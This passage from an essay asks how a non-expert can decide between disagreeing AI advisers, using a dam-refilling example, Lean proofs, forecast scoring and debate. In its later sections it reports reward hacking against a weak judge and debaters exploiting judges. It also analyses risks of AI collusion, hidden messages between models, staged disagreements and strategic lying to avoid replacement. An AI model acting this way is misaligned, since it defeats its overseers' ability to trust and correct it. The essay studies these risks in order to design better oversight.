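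The owner could also investigate the advisers instead of the wall. Suppose the owner is sure that one of them has read the file correctly and thinks each is equally likely to have done so. If the first is correct, refilling has an expected gain of 0.5. If the second is correct, the owner leaves the reservoir empty and gains nothing. Tracing the disagreement to learn which adviser to trust is therefore worth 0.25, a third as much as finding out whether the wall is sound.

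A reversible step may be better than either extreme. Suppose the owner can fill the reservoir partway and drain it quickly if the seepage increases. This gains only 0.3 if the wall is sound, but loses only 0.5 if it isn't.

| Probability that the wall is sound | Refill fully | Fill partway | Leave empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −1.00 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.79 | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0 |
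| 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0 |

Filling partway is the best choice for any probability between 0.625 and about 0.83. The owner no longer has to choose between the two averages, because filling partway is the best choice under either one. It would also produce new readings from a wall under load. But a step is reversible only if the owner could still undo it after learning that it was a mistake. If a cracked wall might give way without warning, filling partway wouldn't be reversible.

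### Checking a proof

For some questions, the owner can avoid judging the advisers. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written as computer code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no researcher can personally verify everything others have proved. If two systems disagree about whether a theorem is true and one produces a proof that Lean accepts, the proof settles the question, and the owner doesn't need to understand it or trust the system that found it.

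In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model. About 45% came with code for the proof-checking program Lean, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error, which broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, and a sign error that breaks a proof is the kind of mistake that Lean would catch. The case also shows why the number of supporting papers can mislead, since the same error affected all three.

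A reader still has to check that the code states the right theorem. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as meaningful but reject any attempt to prove it. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, though OpenAI hadn't claimed it covered more.

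Checking the statement can be a large job. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and the Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated of them carefully. With superintelligent advisers, checking statements could become the main human task. People have to be able to read the claim, even if the proof is very long and strange.

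The checker can also have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that AI agents are very good at finding weaknesses in Lean's proof checker, and that Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs in August 2026. Lean now includes four additional checkers, and one command runs a proof through all of them. One of the four has its own proof of consistency, and another is a translation of that checker into a different programming language. A bug in one language's compiler is unlikely to appear in the other's, so the errors of these two checkers are much closer to independent than those of most pairs of language models.

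For the dam, a proof could show that the control software never opens a gate too quickly, but it couldn't settle a dispute about a hidden crack.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts let us measure Goldman's track records numerically. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares AI forecasters with professional human ones on questions that nobody can answer yet, and scores them once the answers are known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 a team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question more than a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

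Results from another test, ForecastBench, support the same conclusion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the best AI agents were statistically tied with skilled human forecasters on it. The owner can therefore no longer assume that a team of human experts would be a better tie-breaker than a third AI system. At Metaculus, though, four of the ten professionals individually ranked above every bot.

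It is usually better to find a few good advisers than to add many mediocre ones. In the Metaculus results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the top ten bots did.

The outcome the owner cares about may come too late to inform the decision, but the systems can also forecast earlier events. Suppose the more confident system gives a 10% chance that seepage will rise after the next heavy rain, and the other gives 40%. If seepage doesn't rise, the result favours the first system by 3:2, because it gave that outcome a 90% chance and the other gave it 60%. This is weak evidence, but ten independent results like it would favour the first system by about 58:1. The owner would still have to judge whether skill at predicting seepage carries over to predicting collapse.

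### Debate before a judge

If the systems can't produce a proof and there is no time to score forecasts, the owner could have them argue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two systems defend opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. Goldman's doubts about arguments still apply, but each debater has a reason to point out the other's false steps, which the judge might not find alone.

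In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on ten little-known developments in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and the judge could ask questions, accuracy didn't improve.

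Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is hardly evidence of a real effect. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance.

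We can roughly estimate what such verdicts are worth to the owner deciding whether to refill the reservoir. At a pooled probability of 0.75, a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is just above the 57% needed to affect the decision, and the verdict is worth less than 0.01. In the experiments, a weighted vote of several human judges was right 65.3% of the time, which would make its verdict worth about 0.14. These figures assume that the judges are equally accurate for sound and cracked walls and that their errors are unrelated to the advisers'. Engineers would probably differ in accuracy from these judges.

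Debate may be more useful for training systems than for settling a single dispute. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic tried to convince the judge that each solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly.

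This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early tests without a limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long critiques. Carro and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that report related problems. One found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the other found that debaters learned to exploit the judge.

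The gap in capability between a superintelligent debater and its judge would be much larger than in any of these experiments, and the debater could find weaknesses in the judge that nobody has thought to guard against. So the results are encouraging for systems slightly more capable than their judges, but they are weak evidence about systems that are far more capable.

### Advisers with interests of their own

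Debate also assumes that each system wants to win. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an essay on the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs capable enough to matter would probably collude instead. In its analogy, a few children govern a city of sociopaths by rewarding anyone who reports a plot, which works only until the sociopaths can take the treasure for themselves. The essay adds that AI monitors would have to be clever enough to understand the other systems' tricks but not clever enough to be dangerous. It also points out that current models can send each other hidden messages, even when trained separately.

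Even a small chance of collusion greatly reduces the value of agreement. If advisers are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors, two who agree are right 99.7% of the time, as before. But if there is also a 5% chance that all the advisers have secretly settled on a false answer, two who agree are right only about 94% of the time. If ten agree, the figure falls to 92%, because ten honest advisers would all be right only about 60% of the time, while ten colluding ones would always agree. Perfect agreement among many advisers can therefore be a reason for suspicion.

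Disagreement is some evidence that the advisers haven't settled on a common lie, but colluding systems could stage a dispute if they knew how the owner would respond. For example, if they wanted the reservoir partly full, they might report 0.9 and 0.6 so that the owner would take the cautious middle course.

Supporters of using several AI systems reply that a diverse group catches more errors than any single member. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that diverse groups explore more possible solutions and are slower to settle on a wrong one. For example, early studies seemed to show that stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and research on the rival theory that bacteria caused them almost stopped. A few dissenters continued it and turned out to be right.

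Studies of AI systems offer some evidence of this benefit. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar AI judges, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels written by weaker ones, the strong models gained more on tasks where the two had initially differed more.

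These results address honest mistakes better than collusion. Singer and Garzino Demo's case is about discovery, where the members of a group all want to find the answer. Systems with different goals may find it harder to agree on a lie, but they could still share an interest in misleading the owner, for instance to avoid being replaced. Variety is also hard to get, because more capable models have tended to make more similar mistakes. But the essay's pessimism depends on the assumption that the systems can coordinate and expect to gain more from doing so than from exposing one another. Neither is certain, and an owner can make coordination harder by keeping the systems apart and using each for only one task.

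An owner who suspects collusion should rely most on evidence that doesn't depend on the advisers' honesty. A valid proof is still valid if a hostile system wrote it, although such a system might also look for bugs in the proof checker. A core drilled from the wall by the owner's own engineers is also hard to fake. Track records are less secure, because a system could forecast honestly for years and lie only about the decision that mattered to its goals. Debate is the least secure, because it fails if both debaters are trying to lead the judge to the same wrong answer.
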